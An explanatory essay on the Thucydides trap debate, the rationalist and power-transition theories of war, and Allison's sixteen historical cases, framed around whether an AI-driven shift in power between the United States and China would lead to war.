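# The Thucydides trap dispute and what peaceful power transitions suggest about AI-driven shifts in power

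## The claim that rising powers usually meet war, and why AI revived it

The Thucydides trap is the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling power, the state that leads in a region or domain. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, popularized the phrase in the 2010s as a warning about the United States and China. He took it from Thucydides, the Athenian general who wrote a history of the war between Athens and Sparta (431 to 404 BC). In the English version that Allison quotes, Thucydides says war became inevitable because of "the rise of Athens, and the fear that this inspired in Sparta".

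People now apply the old claim to advanced AI, which some expect to shift the balance of power between states much faster than trade or population growth ever did. Whether Thucydides' sentence is a useful guide to such a shift depends first on whether it accurately explains the Peloponnesian War, and scholars disagree about even that.

### Athens and Sparta

Allison tells the story in *The Thucydides Trap*, a September 2015 article from the Belfer Center. Over about half a century, Athens had grown into a great naval power and a centre of philosophy, drama and democracy. Sparta had been the leading land power in the Peloponnese, the southern peninsula of Greece, for a century. As Athens grew, it wanted a larger say, which the Spartans saw as ungrateful and a threat to the order they had set up. Both cities gathered allies. When two second-tier cities, Corinth and Corcyra (now Corfu), fought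 each other, Sparta felt it had to defend Corinth, Athens backed Corcyra, and the local conflict became a general war.

Classicists and strategists object to this on several points. The famous line is only "a version" of the words that close Thucydides' introduction, as the classicist Neville Morley notes in *Thucydides and International Relations*. A commentary in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, compares the one-sentence summary with Thucydides' long and tangled account of the immediate causes, in which smaller cities jostled and fought until their alliances pulled in the two strongest. David Pritchard, writing for the University of Queensland (2026), emphasizes the role of those allies. Athens was taking them from Sparta and attacking the ones that refused to switch, and in 432 BC they told the Spartans to act or lose them. On Pritchard's account, Sparta still feared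 Athens, but because its own alliance might soon collapse. A more damaging objection is that Athens had stopped growing. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, cites a chapter in Richard Ned Lebow and Barry Strauss's 1991 volume that rejects the rising-power account on this ground. The political scientist Joseph Nye, drawing on the historian Donald Kagan, also holds that Athenian power had stagnated, and that a series of Athenian policy mistakes persuaded Sparta that war was worth the risk.

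Joshua Rovner, a scholar of strategy at American University, goes further in *The Real Thucydides Trap* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article. He argues that no power transition was under way and that the real trap was a different one. Athens and Sparta had settled into a balance in the decade before the war. Athens had more than 300 triremes, rowed warships built to ram and sink enemy ships, and an empire whose tribute paid for the fleet. Sparta had an army perhaps six times the size of Athens's. Neither could reach the other's main force, and both knew it. *Thucydides and the Long War Problem* (2017), an earlier version of Rovner's argument, compares this balance to what strategists now call cross-domain deterrence, in which strength in one domain, such as the sea, discourages an attack in another.

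On his account, the balance broke down because each side believed it could win quickly without facing the enemy where the enemy was strong. The Athenians planned to stay behind their walls and raid the Peloponnesian coast, hoping that Sparta's enslaved farm workers, the Helots, would revolt. They had money for three years. The Spartans marched out to lure the Athenians into a land battle and hoped to borrow the Persian navy. The Athenians stayed inside, no Helot revolt saved their plan, and the Persians had no interest in fighting Sparta's war. Since each city was safe in its own domain and thought the stakes too high to give up, they fought for 27 years. Sparta won in 404 BC, but in 371 BC Thebes beat it so badly that it never recovered its place.

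Rovner's argument explains the war's length better than its outbreak. Hope of an easy victory makes a state more willing to fight, but does not give it a reason to. And if Pritchard is right that Athens was drawing away Sparta's allies, the balance of power was less settled than Rovner suggests. Still, he has identified a path to war that requires no change in relative strength, and he thinks the United States and China are on it. China is stronger on land in East Asia and the United States is stronger at sea, which ought to deter both. Yet planners in both countries count on a paralysing first blow, and AI strengthens that hope. Rovner cites a March 2026 RAND study of writings by China's military, which expects AI to speed up intelligence work and decisions and to make sudden attacks from several directions possible. American planners, he says, expect much the same of their own systems.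 He contrasts these expectations with the American air campaign in Iran earlier in 2026. US forces controlled the air from the start and bombed more than 13,000 targets, but the regime did not give in, even though Iran was a far weaker opponent than China would be.

### How the phrase reached Allison

The American novelist Herman Wouk used the term before Allison, in the 1980s, to warn of where the Cold War could lead, as the Chinese scholar Wang Wen pointed out in 2016. According to the reference article *Thucydides Trap*, only Chinese scholars noticed the earlier use after Allison revived the phrase. The word historian Barry Popik records in *Thucydides Trap* that *The New York Times* was crediting Allison with the label by January 2011. Allison's *Thucydides's Trap Has Been Sprung in the Pacific* (2012), published in the *Financial Times*, applied it to China. He expected the Chinese economy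 to overtake the American one within a decade, and thought it unsurprising that China would then want to revise rules that others had written. He wrote that most challenges of this kind had ended in war.

The 2015 article counts sixteen rivalries over five hundred years, twelve of which ended in war. It argues that the rising state comes to feel entitled to more influence, while the ruling state becomes fearful and determined to keep things as they are. Under that strain, a crisis that the two governments would otherwise contain can escalate into a war neither wanted, even if neither planned it or was more reckless than usual. Allison's example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914.

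Allison's wording varies, and readers have often taken his claim to be stronger than it is. He wrote in 2015 that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China is "more likely than not", and in *Destined for War* (2017) he called a violent clash "the rule, not the exception". But he has always denied that war is inevitable. Four of his sixteen rivalries stayed peaceful, but this required large and painful changes by both the challenger and the challenged. He repeated the point in the Carnegie Council's *Graham Allison on "Destined for War"* (2017), where he wanted the adjustments to start with American policy on the South China Sea and the Korean Peninsula. He told Harvard's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences that he did not mean the book to be fatalistic, and he offered the Cold War as a model, since the two sides competed ruthlessly for four decades but avoided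 direct war.

The claim is therefore about probability, and the word "inevitable" comes from Thucydides' translators. Even that word may be too strong. Alan Misenheimer (2019), in *Thucydides' Other "Traps"*, a case study for the US National Defense University, found that Thucydides' text does not support any general rule about what must happen when a rising power meets a ruling one. A claim about probability needs a fair sample of past cases rather than a quotation, and critics have challenged Allison's sample ever since.

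### Xi and Trump in 2026

Xi Jinping, China's president, has described the trap in different ways. By February 2014 he had said that everyone needed to work together to avoid it. In Seattle in September 2015 he said there was "no such thing", but that great powers might create such traps for themselves if they kept miscalculating. In 2026 he again described it as a danger to overcome.

When Xi received Donald Trump in Beijing on 14 May 2026, he asked whether China and the United States could overcome the Thucydides trap and find a new model for relations between major countries. According to the official Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), he proposed "constructive strategic stability" as the way out, meaning a mainly cooperative relationship with limits on competition and differences that both sides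 can manage. In the same talks he warned that mishandling Taiwan could bring "clashes and even conflicts", and told the American side to take extra care over it.

Trump did not take up the question. In the transcript that Senate Democrats published as *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026), he replied by praising the children at the welcoming ceremony, his friendship with Xi and the business leaders he had brought along. He answered later on social media, as Farrow and Fishel (2026) reported in *Trump responds to Xi's 'Thucydides Trap' comment about America's decline*. Trump took Xi to have called the United States a declining nation, agreed that it had been one under Joe Biden, and said that it was now the "hottest" country in the world. Xi had given no sign of meaning Biden, and he had not mentioned decline in his opening remarks. A listener who knows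 the theory can still easily hear it there, because the theory casts one country as Sparta, the established power facing a rising one.

Xi returned to the phrase at the White House on 24 September 2026, this time as a statement. "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome", he said, according to Xinhua's *Full text* of the remarks (2026). He said competition between the two countries should be a race in which each tries to catch up with the other, not a wrestling match that one must lose. He also called both countries leaders in artificial intelligence, with a shared responsibility to keep it under human control. Gerui Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, thought the sentence on the trap might be the most consequential of the visit. Trump spoke of common interests and of the American pilots who fought for China in the Second World War, according to Garekar (2026)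 in *Trump, Xi urge pursuit of common ground as they meet*.

American critics took the phrase as an insult. In posts quoted in Hilden's *Trump labeled 'weird' as Xi delivers blunt warning right to his face*, the former ambassador Michael McFaul and the strategist Phillips O'Brien interpreted Xi as saying that China was rising and the United States declining, and faulted Trump for not objecting. Others see the phrase as useful rhetoric for China. A commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute argues that it presents China as the responsible party and the United States as the one likely to fall into the trap. In *Why China Weaponized the Thucydides Trap*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Smith and Zhang (2026) complain that the phrase treats a rising power as if it only reacted to others.

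They have a point about the theory as well as about Xi. If the ruling power's fear causes the war, then the ruling power has to do most to ease that fear, which is why a Chinese leader would find the idea useful. In Allison's own version, both sides have to adjust. Whether rising powers tend to meet war is a separate question about history and incentives.

### What AI has to do with it

A power shift is a change in the relative strength of two states, whether or not one overtakes the other. A power transition is a power shift in which a rising state catches up with or overtakes the leading one. By Allison's figures, China's economy grew from 10 percent of the size of the American economy in 1980 to 101 percent in 2014, after adjusting for price differences between the two countries. At market exchange rates, it grew from 7 percent to 60 percent. This power shift therefore counts as a power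 transition only if the figures are adjusted for prices.

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Sparta's decision looks like one if its leaders thought they would lose their allies if they waited. A state starts a pre-emptive war because it thinks it is about to be attacked. Rovner's worry that boasts about American technology might persuade China to shoot first in a crisis is about this kind of war. Better communication in a crisis may calm a government that fears an immediate attack, but it does little for one that fears being weaker in ten years, because a state that is growing stronger cannot easily make a binding promise not to use its future strength (theorists call this the commitment problem).

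Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, such as writing software, designing experiments or planning a military supply line. It could shift power between states because a country's strength depends heavily on skilled work. Skilled workers take decades to raise and train, while running another copy of a program takes chips and electricity. A state with AGI could therefore add the equivalent of a great many engineers and analysts without adding people, and put them to work on its economy, weapons or cyber operations. If AI systems also did the work of improving AI, progress might become very rapid, a prospect known as an intelligence explosion, and a lead of months might grow into one that no rival could close. Some people expect a much smaller shift, because new technologies have usually spread slowly through factories and armies,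 and because rivals copy them.

Even if the strong version is right, the result might not resemble Athens and Sparta, where, in Allison's account, the challenger grows and the leader becomes afraid. If the United States reached AGI first, the ruling power would be pulling ahead, and China would be the one with reason to fear the future. If China reached it first, the old pattern would return, but with little time for the slow, painful adjustments that Allison thinks kept the peace in the past. Rovner raises another possibility, that AI barely changes the real balance of power but convinces both governments that they could win quickly.

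Some past shifts in power ended peacefully and others led to war. Britain gave up its primacy to the United States without a fight, then went to war with Germany within a few years. Which past shifts, if any, does an AI-driven shift resemble?

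## Theory: when a shift in power gives a reason to fight

Comparing an AI-driven shift in power with past ones requires some idea of why a shift would lead a government to choose war. A rival's growth is not enough to explain that choice, because war kills people and destroys property, and two governments that can both see roughly how a war would end could agree on that outcome now and avoid the losses. Much of the modern theory of war starts from the puzzle of why governments sometimes fight anyway, which the American political scientist James Fearon put in its standard form.

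### Why rivals should be able to settle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states that can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20). Both therefore prefer any split that gives each side between $30 and $70. More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides cA and cB. Both then prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. Theorists call this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so some bargain exists as long as war costs something.

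When power shifts, p changes and the bargaining range moves, but it does not close. The rising state can demand more, and the ruling state still does better by conceding than by fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows why. Suppose a rising state holds 30 percent of a disputed territory, would win a war over all of it with probability 0.6, and expects the fighting to destroy a fifth of its value. War is worth 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, to the rising state. Because it has only 0.30, it is dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than accept the status quo. The ruling state can concede 0.48 and keep 0.52, whereas fighting would give it an expected 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. The difference of 0.20 is the value the war would have destroyed. A ruling state that knows its rival's strength, and does not expect that strength to grow further, should therefore choose accommodation, however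 dissatisfied the rival is.

Fearon finds two main reasons rational governments can still miss such a bargain. One is private information. If each side in the $100 example is sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Talks may not settle this disagreement, because governments have reasons to exaggerate their strength and revealing a war plan may ruin it. A rising state may even start a war to prove that it is stronger than others think.

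Powell thinks that this explanation, though useful, gets the effect of information backwards in some wars. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions to find out. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain grew more certain about him and less willing to settle, so better information brought the war closer.

Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a bargain to war but one of them will later have reason to break it. Powell argues that disputes over prizes that can't be divided, such as a throne or a holy site, are also commitment problems. Two claimants could avoid fighting by drawing lots, with each side's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning a war. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have allocated construction contracts by lot. But a state that lost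 the draw could still go to war.

### A two-period example

Suppose a declining state and a rising state compete for a prize, such as a province's revenue, worth 1 in each of two periods. They can divide it peacefully each time, or the declining state can fight at the start, in which case the winner takes the prize in both periods. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and p2 in the second, and war costs it c.

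War now is worth 2 × p1 − c to the declining state. If there is peace, the rising state will be stronger in the second period and will offer only just enough to prevent a war. That offer will be p2 − c, which is what the declining state would get by fighting then, or nothing if the cost is greater than its chance of winning. In the first period the rising state can offer at most the whole prize, which is worth 1, so peace is worth at most 1 + max(0, p2 − c), where "max" means the larger of the two numbers.

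| Chance of winning now | Chance later | Cost of war | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Peace |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |

The war in the middle row leaves both states worse off than a binding deal would. If the rising state could commit to handing over 0.65 in each period, the declining state would get 1.3, more than the 1.2 it expects from war. The rising state would keep 0.7, more than the 0.6 it could get from war at best. But in the second period the declining state would have only a one-in-ten chance of winning a war, and it would lose 0.2 by fighting. Its threat to fight would not be credible, so the rising state would have no reason to hand over the 0.65. The declining state can foresee this, so it attacks while its odds are still good.

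The cost of war has a threshold effect. If the declining state's chance is 0.7 now, it fights when its later chance and the cost are both below 0.4 (in general, below 2 × p1 − 1). Raising the cost from 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore not prevent the war in the middle row. Any cost above 0.4 prevents war, however far the declining state is about to fall.

Two periods are too few to separate the size of a shift from its speed, so suppose there are ten, with a prize of 1 in each and a total cost of war of 1. The declining state again starts with a 0.7 chance of winning, so war at the outset is worth 6 (10 × 0.7 − 1). If its chance drops to 0.43 before the second period and stays there, war in the second period is worth only 2.87 (9 × 0.43 − 1). Peace in the first period is then worth at most 3.87, even if the declining state gets that period's whole prize, so it attacks at once. If its chance instead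 falls by 0.03 each period, it still ends at 0.43, but war in the second period is worth 5.03 (9 × 0.67 − 1). Peace in the first period can then be worth 6.03, so the declining state waits, and it does the same in every later period. During a slow decline, it stays strong enough that the rising state must keep making concessions, so neither state has to rely on a promise about the distant future.

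### What the declining state fears

Fearon's model has no last period, but the reasoning is the same. The two states agree about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later, so the war does not come from a misjudgment. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no invasion. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage over it because the United States relied on oil. Fearon also concludes that a rising state with modest aims has nearly the same difficulty as an aggressive one, because the distrust comes from the situation. It can sincerely promise restraint, but its rival knows that it will have an incentive to ask for more.

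Germany and Russia before the First World War show both the strength and the limits of the argument. German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Even without attacking Germany, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and so endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could in principle have promised to hold back, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He does not claim that fear of decline caused the war by itself. At the start of the July crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria have its way with Serbia, but their fear of decline made them more willing to risk war.

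The model also implies that a rising state could avoid war without having to be trusted, by giving up some of the sources of its new strength or letting its rival gain as well. Fearon interprets an old diplomatic custom this way. When one European power took territory, the others expected "compensation", which reduced their reason to attack it. This works only if the state can hand over or share the source of its strength, and if the other side can see that it has done so.

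### How large and how fast

Under Powell's general condition, war follows if what the rising state could secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus. That surplus is the total benefits minus what the two sides could get by force. If power shifts once and both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition simplifies, and the declining state fights if Δ × (1 − d) > d. Here Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, and d is the fraction of the benefits that war would destroy.

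If war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, the shift has to exceed about 11 percentage points to give a reason to fight, and if war would destroy a fifth, it has to exceed 25 points. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough, because it would have to exceed 100 points. By this test, a state that expects nuclear retaliation should almost never start a preventive war, unless it thinks it can destroy or block the other side's weapons first.

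Powell shows that the same condition covers pre-emptive war. If striking first gives a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating hands that advantage to its rival and, in effect, suddenly declines. Fearon compares a state's chance of winning if it attacks first with its chance if it is attacked first. If the difference exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful division can hold, even though both would prefer one. He doubts that this often happens in so pure a form. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the offensive, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years, and the advantage of moving first began to concern them only late in the crisis. He thinks such an advantage mostly narrows the range of possible bargains, which makes other problems harder to solve. If he is right, the hopes of a paralysing first strike that Rovner finds among American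 and Chinese planners would be most dangerous in a crisis that had begun for another reason.

Concessions can also shift power when the thing conceded is a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it thought he would use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Fearon later proved that such a series of demands should stay peaceful if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, since the stronger side then asks for a little more each time and the weaker side gives way. War becomes possible when a single concession shifts the balance sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might. Powell calculates that the shift has to be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of them, the shift has to be at least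 25 percentage points, and he thinks few pieces of territory matter that much.

Powell adds a reason for war that requires no shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival forever, but only at such expense that one war to remove the threat looks cheaper. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. He wondered whether the country's duty to future generations might require it to start the war at the best moment, though it never did.

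All of these models assume that war settles the dispute permanently. In the two-period example, attacking is worthwhile because the winner keeps the prize for good. If victory in the middle row of the table secured only the first period's prize, war would be worth 0.5 instead of 1.2, and the declining state would accept peace. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the standard commitment argument explains how a war starts but not how it ends. If a state fights because it cannot trust its rival's promises, it is unclear why it would trust the promises in a peace treaty, unless the war has destroyed the rival. This matters for anyone considering a preventive strike, because a rival that can rebuild in a few years will present the same problem again.

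### Power transition theory: the challenger attacks

An older theory holds that the rising state starts the war. A. F. K. Organski proposed it in *World Politics* (1958) and developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). They pictured international politics as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it and weaker states further down. The dominant state sets the rules of trade, diplomacy and security, which benefit it and its friends most. Countries move up mainly through growth at home, as they industrialize and their governments learn to tax and organize their people. Other states can do little to stop this.

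War becomes likely when a challenger is roughly as powerful as the leader and dissatisfied with the leader's rules. A challenger that is far behind would lose a war, and a satisfied one has no reason to start one even after it has caught up. The leader does not want to overturn an order that it built, so the challenger starts the war. Versions of the theory differ on whether the challenger attacks shortly before or shortly after it overtakes the leader. All of them contradict the classical idea of the balance of power, in which equality makes states cautious and a large lead tempts the leader to attack.

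Organski himself was cautious about applying the theory to China. Kim and Gates (2015) note in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that he predicted China's rise in 1958, decades before most people took it seriously, but held back from predicting a great war between China and the United States.

From the standpoint of bargaining theory, the weak part of the argument is dissatisfaction. Kim and Morrow (1992), in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, ask why grievances would accumulate. A growing state can press for changes as soon as it is strong enough to get them, and other states can foresee its growth and make concessions gradually. By the time it reaches parity, it should have little left to complain about. Parity also has no special significance in their model, where it makes no difference whether the rising state is moving to 70, 100 or 130 percent of the other's strength.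 The likelihood of war depends instead on how each side feels about the changing risks. A rising state is readier to fight if it likes taking risks, dislikes the status quo and expects to lose little by fighting.

They also doubt that any state chooses a great war because of a power transition, since a state that expected a long and bloody war would not start one. They argue that power shifts cause small wars, a few of which grow into great ones when linked disputes and alliances draw in other powers. The Thirty Years' War grew out of a revolt in Bohemia, and the First World War out of Austria's attack on Serbia.

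Organski and Kugler's defenders could reply that ruling powers often refuse to give way in time because of pride, domestic politics or a belief that the rules are fair. This is plausible, and close to Allison's description of a ruling state determined to keep things as they are. But it moves much of the explanation from the challenger to the leader. It also makes the theory harder to test, because it is easy to call a state dissatisfied once it has gone to war. A fair test has to measure dissatisfaction beforehand, for instance from a state's alliances or stated demands.

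### Copeland: the declining power attacks

Dale Copeland's dynamic differentials theory, set out in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), holds that major wars begin when a dominant military power becomes convinced that it is about to decline steeply and cannot prevent it. Such a state has a reason to fight soon, whereas a rising state has reason to wait, because each year of peace improves its position. Copeland therefore rejects the idea that rising states are the usual aggressors. A state with a strong army but a smaller economy or population than its rival is the most likely to expect a steep decline, because it cannot count on keeping its lead.

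Copeland agrees with Fearon and Powell about who attacks, but he adds a condition about the number of great powers. When there are several, a declining state has to be clearly stronger than each of the others before it starts a major war, since even a victory over an equal would leave it exposed to the rest. When there are only two, it has no third power to worry about and may attack from rough equality. So near-equality, which power transition theory treats as dangerous, should restrain a declining state much more when there are several great powers than when there are two. His later books, on trade and American foreign policy, defend a perspective he calls "dynamic realism", according to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft.

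Copeland's theory depends on governments' beliefs about the future, which are often wrong. A government may mistake a few bad years for permanent decline, or overestimate a rival that is about to stagnate. Kim and Morrow's argument also applies to Copeland's theory, because a declining state that foresaw a ruinous war would hesitate to start it. The theory works best for a state that expects to win quickly now but to be in a hopeless position later.

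### Debs and Monteiro: when nobody can be sure

In most models, a power shift simply happens to two states, as economic growth does. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in military strength. The other side can therefore threaten to attack if it sees the investment. Suppose that in the two-period example the fall from 0.7 to 0.1 happens only if the rising state builds a new weapon. If the declining state can see the work begin, it will attack, since war is worth 1.2 to it and peace 1.0. The rising state knows this, so it does not build the weapon. Debs and Monteiro find that when the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war keeps the peace without being carried out.

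If the work is easy to hide, the rising state may hope to finish it before anyone notices, and its rival has to act on suspicion. In the same example, suppose the declining state keeps its 0.7 chance in the second period if there is no weapon. Peace is then worth up to 1.5 to the declining state if its rival is not building a weapon, and 1.0 if it is. War is worth 1.2, so the declining state attacks once it thinks a secret programme is more than 60 percent likely. Up to four in ten of these attacks would be against a state that had built nothing. If war cost 0.1 instead of 0.2, a suspicion of just over 50 percent would be enough.

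Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which followed years of dispute over weapons programmes that turned out not to be active. They also criticised several points in an article on the war by the political scientist David Lake. In a reply on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Lake identified the main innovation of their model as the time lag between a state's investment and the resulting increase in its strength, during which its rival can attack.

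Their argument combines Fearon's two explanations, that the rising state cannot commit itself to staying weak and that its rival cannot check whether it is doing so. Inspection does not help with ordinary economic growth, which everyone can already see and which inspection cannot stop. But when the shift comes from a programme that a government can start or stop, inspection can greatly reduce the need for trust, provided that inspectors can tell a dangerous programme from a harmless one. Whether inspection would help with AI therefore depends largely on whether an AI project is more like a growing economy or a hidden weapon.

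### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Who starts the war | When | What keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon and Powell | Usually the declining state | Before a large, fast shift | Slow change, costly war, or concessions that limit future strength |
| Organski and Kugler | A dissatisfied challenger | Around parity | A satisfied challenger, or a leader far ahead |
| Copeland | A dominant military power that expects steep decline | While it is still strong | Belief that decline is mild or reversible; with several great powers, also the lack of a clear lead |
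| Debs and Monteiro | The state that suspects a hidden build-up | Before the build-up takes effect | Reliable inspection, or costly war |

The theories disagree most clearly about who attacks. Organski and Kugler expect challengers to start most of the wars, around parity, while the other theories expect ruling powers to start them while still ahead. Allison's account of Athens and Sparta fits the second pattern better. But the side that declares war is not always the side that made it unavoidable, so a historian also needs to know what each government expected. The theories predict that a declining power's leaders talked about time running out, and that a challenger's leaders talked about rules they found unfair and felt ready to overturn.

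Peaceful cases are harder to use because several theories can explain the same one. A ruling power may give way without a fight because the challenger is content with the existing order, the shift is slow, war would be too destructive, or other enemies are more pressing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases in which some of the conditions held and others did not. For example, a rapid shift that stayed peaceful even though war seemed likely to do little damage would count against Powell's theory. A dissatisfied challenger that reached parity and kept the peace would count against Organski and Kugler's.

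Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two pairs of states may face the same incentives and the same uncertainty, and chance may lead one pair to fight and not the other. If he is right, a theory of power shifts can at best predict how much more often war breaks out under some conditions than under others. Testing it would then require many cases, including shifts that ended in peace and pairs of states that had no shift.

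## Allison's sixteen cases and the dispute over the count

Organski and Kugler began with four wars and asked whether a power transition had come before each. The political scientist Steve Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, objects that this design could never find a transition without a war. Allison's count is better in this respect, since four of its sixteen cases are peaceful. But it includes no pairs of states without a shift in power, and this weakens his conclusion more than any of the mistakes critics find in particular cases.

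### How Allison's team chose the cases

The team at Harvard's Belfer Center set out to find every case since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. According to the center's *Resources and Methodology*, the researchers began with broad histories by writers such as A. J. P. Taylor and Paul Kennedy, and with surveys by the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Jack Levy. They noted each contest between a rising and a ruling power that these writers identified, then checked it against leading accounts of the period. Where historians differed, the team followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. They deliberately avoided original interpretations.

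This procedure makes it harder for a researcher to pick only convenient cases. It also makes the list depend on what historians choose to cover, and they write at length about rivalries that led to war but briefly, if at all, about one country peacefully passing another in output. A list built from general histories will probably miss some peaceful shifts for that reason alone.

The team looked for "a rapid shift in the balance of power" but set no numerical threshold for its speed or size. It used "rise" and "rule" as historians conventionally do. A ruling power might lead a region, as the Habsburgs led continental Europe in the sixteenth century, or a domain, as Britain led at sea in the nineteenth. The Belfer Center concedes most of what critics say about measurement, including that nobody has an agreed measure of national power and that economic output has to be combined with judgments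 about technology, organization and the competence of governments. It also wants to consider how leaders perceived a shift.

War is easier to define. Allison's team counts any military conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year, the threshold used by the Correlates of War project, a database of wars since 1816. The team labels every other case "no war", though the outcomes vary widely. MacDougall (2017), in *Destined for War*, a review essay with the same title as Allison's book, compares two of them, Britain's concessions to the United States and the Cold War. A government trying to keep the peace could draw opposite lessons from the two.

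The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* has a short history of each rivalry. This is the list as it appears in the book:

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war |
| First half of 16th century | France | Habsburgs | War (1519–59, with pauses) |
| 16th and 17th centuries | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | War (several, 1526–1699) |
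| First half of 17th century | Habsburgs | Sweden | War (Thirty Years' War, Swedish part 1630–48) |
| Mid to late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | War (three, 1652–74) |
| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Great Britain | War (four, 1689–1763) |
| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | Britain | France | War (1792–1815, with pauses) |
| Mid-19th century | France and Britain | Russia | War (Crimean War, 1853–56) |
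| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | War (1870–71) |
| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | War (1894–95 and 1904–05) |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No war |
| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | War (First World War, 1914–18) |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | War (Second World War, 1939–45) |
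| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | War (Second World War, 1941–45) |
| 1940s to 1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war |
| 1990s onward | Britain and France | Germany | No war |

MacDougall points out that Allison cited eleven wars in fifteen cases from 2012 to 2014. The figure became twelve in sixteen in 2015. Between the 2015 article and the 2017 book, the team also replaced one peaceful case, Japan's overtaking of the Soviet economy in the 1970s and 1980s, with another, Portugal and Spain. MacDougall concludes only that the figure is less rigorous than it sounds. But the change also removed a recent, economic overtaking of a nuclear power, which is much closer to the present rivalry than a dispute over Atlantic islands in the 1490s.

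### Do the rivalries fit the description?

Some of the rising powers were never close to displacing anyone. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 even though its leaders knew that the American economy was several times larger. The Belfer Center itself describes Russia before the Crimean War as a "colossus with feet of clay". Russia's army was larger than the British and French armies combined, but so backward in equipment and organization that it lost on its own territory. England fought three wars against the Dutch in the seventeenth century, after which Dutch supremacy in trade and at sea still "held firm".

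Allison has a reasonable answer to part of this. His criterion requires only a threat to displace the ruling power, which need not succeed, and the British and French did fear Russia in 1853. The answer works less well for Japan. American leaders objected to Japan's conquests in China and cut off its supplies of raw materials, but they had little reason to fear that Japan would become the stronger country. Japan's own position would worsen for as long as the embargo lasted, so Pearl Harbor looks more like the preventive war in Fearon's and Powell's models than like a ruling power's reaction to a rival's growth.

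Other cases overlap. The Second World War accounts for two of the twelve wars. The Habsburgs appear in three consecutive rivalries, and for about thirty years they are both the rising power against France and the ruling power against the Ottomans. Those two rivalries were also connected. After Charles V, the Habsburg emperor, captured the French king Francis I in battle in 1525, the French sought an alliance with Sultan Suleiman, who invaded Hungary in 1526.

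Critics also think that Allison sometimes names the wrong ruling power. Levy, whose work the Harvard team used to compile its list, raises this objection in his review of a book by Chan in *Roundtable XII-2* by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020). He objects that Allison presents the First World War as a struggle between Britain and Germany, although German leaders worried most about the growth of Russia. The case file does describe a second Thucydides trap between Germany and Russia, and Allison's book has a few pages on it, but Levy thinks they read like a late addition. The war would stay in the count if the case were relabelled, since a power shift preceded it either way, but the lesson would change because Germany would become the state that feared decline.

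Levy also repeats a criticism by the political scientist William Thompson, that Allison mixes contests for regional dominance with contests for global leadership and never asks whether the two turn violent equally often. Levy suspects that they do not. He and Thompson found that European states usually formed alliances against a power that threatened to dominate the continent, but rarely against the leading global power. Chan finds it odd that Allison still counts Britain and France as ruling powers in the 1990s, long after the United States had surpassed them.

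Allison can reply that he defined leadership by region or domain, and that Britain and France led western Europe politically. But he has no rule for choosing the domain. If Britain and France can be ruling powers in 1990, Spain can be one in the Caribbean in 1898, when the United States defeated it and took most of its remaining empire.

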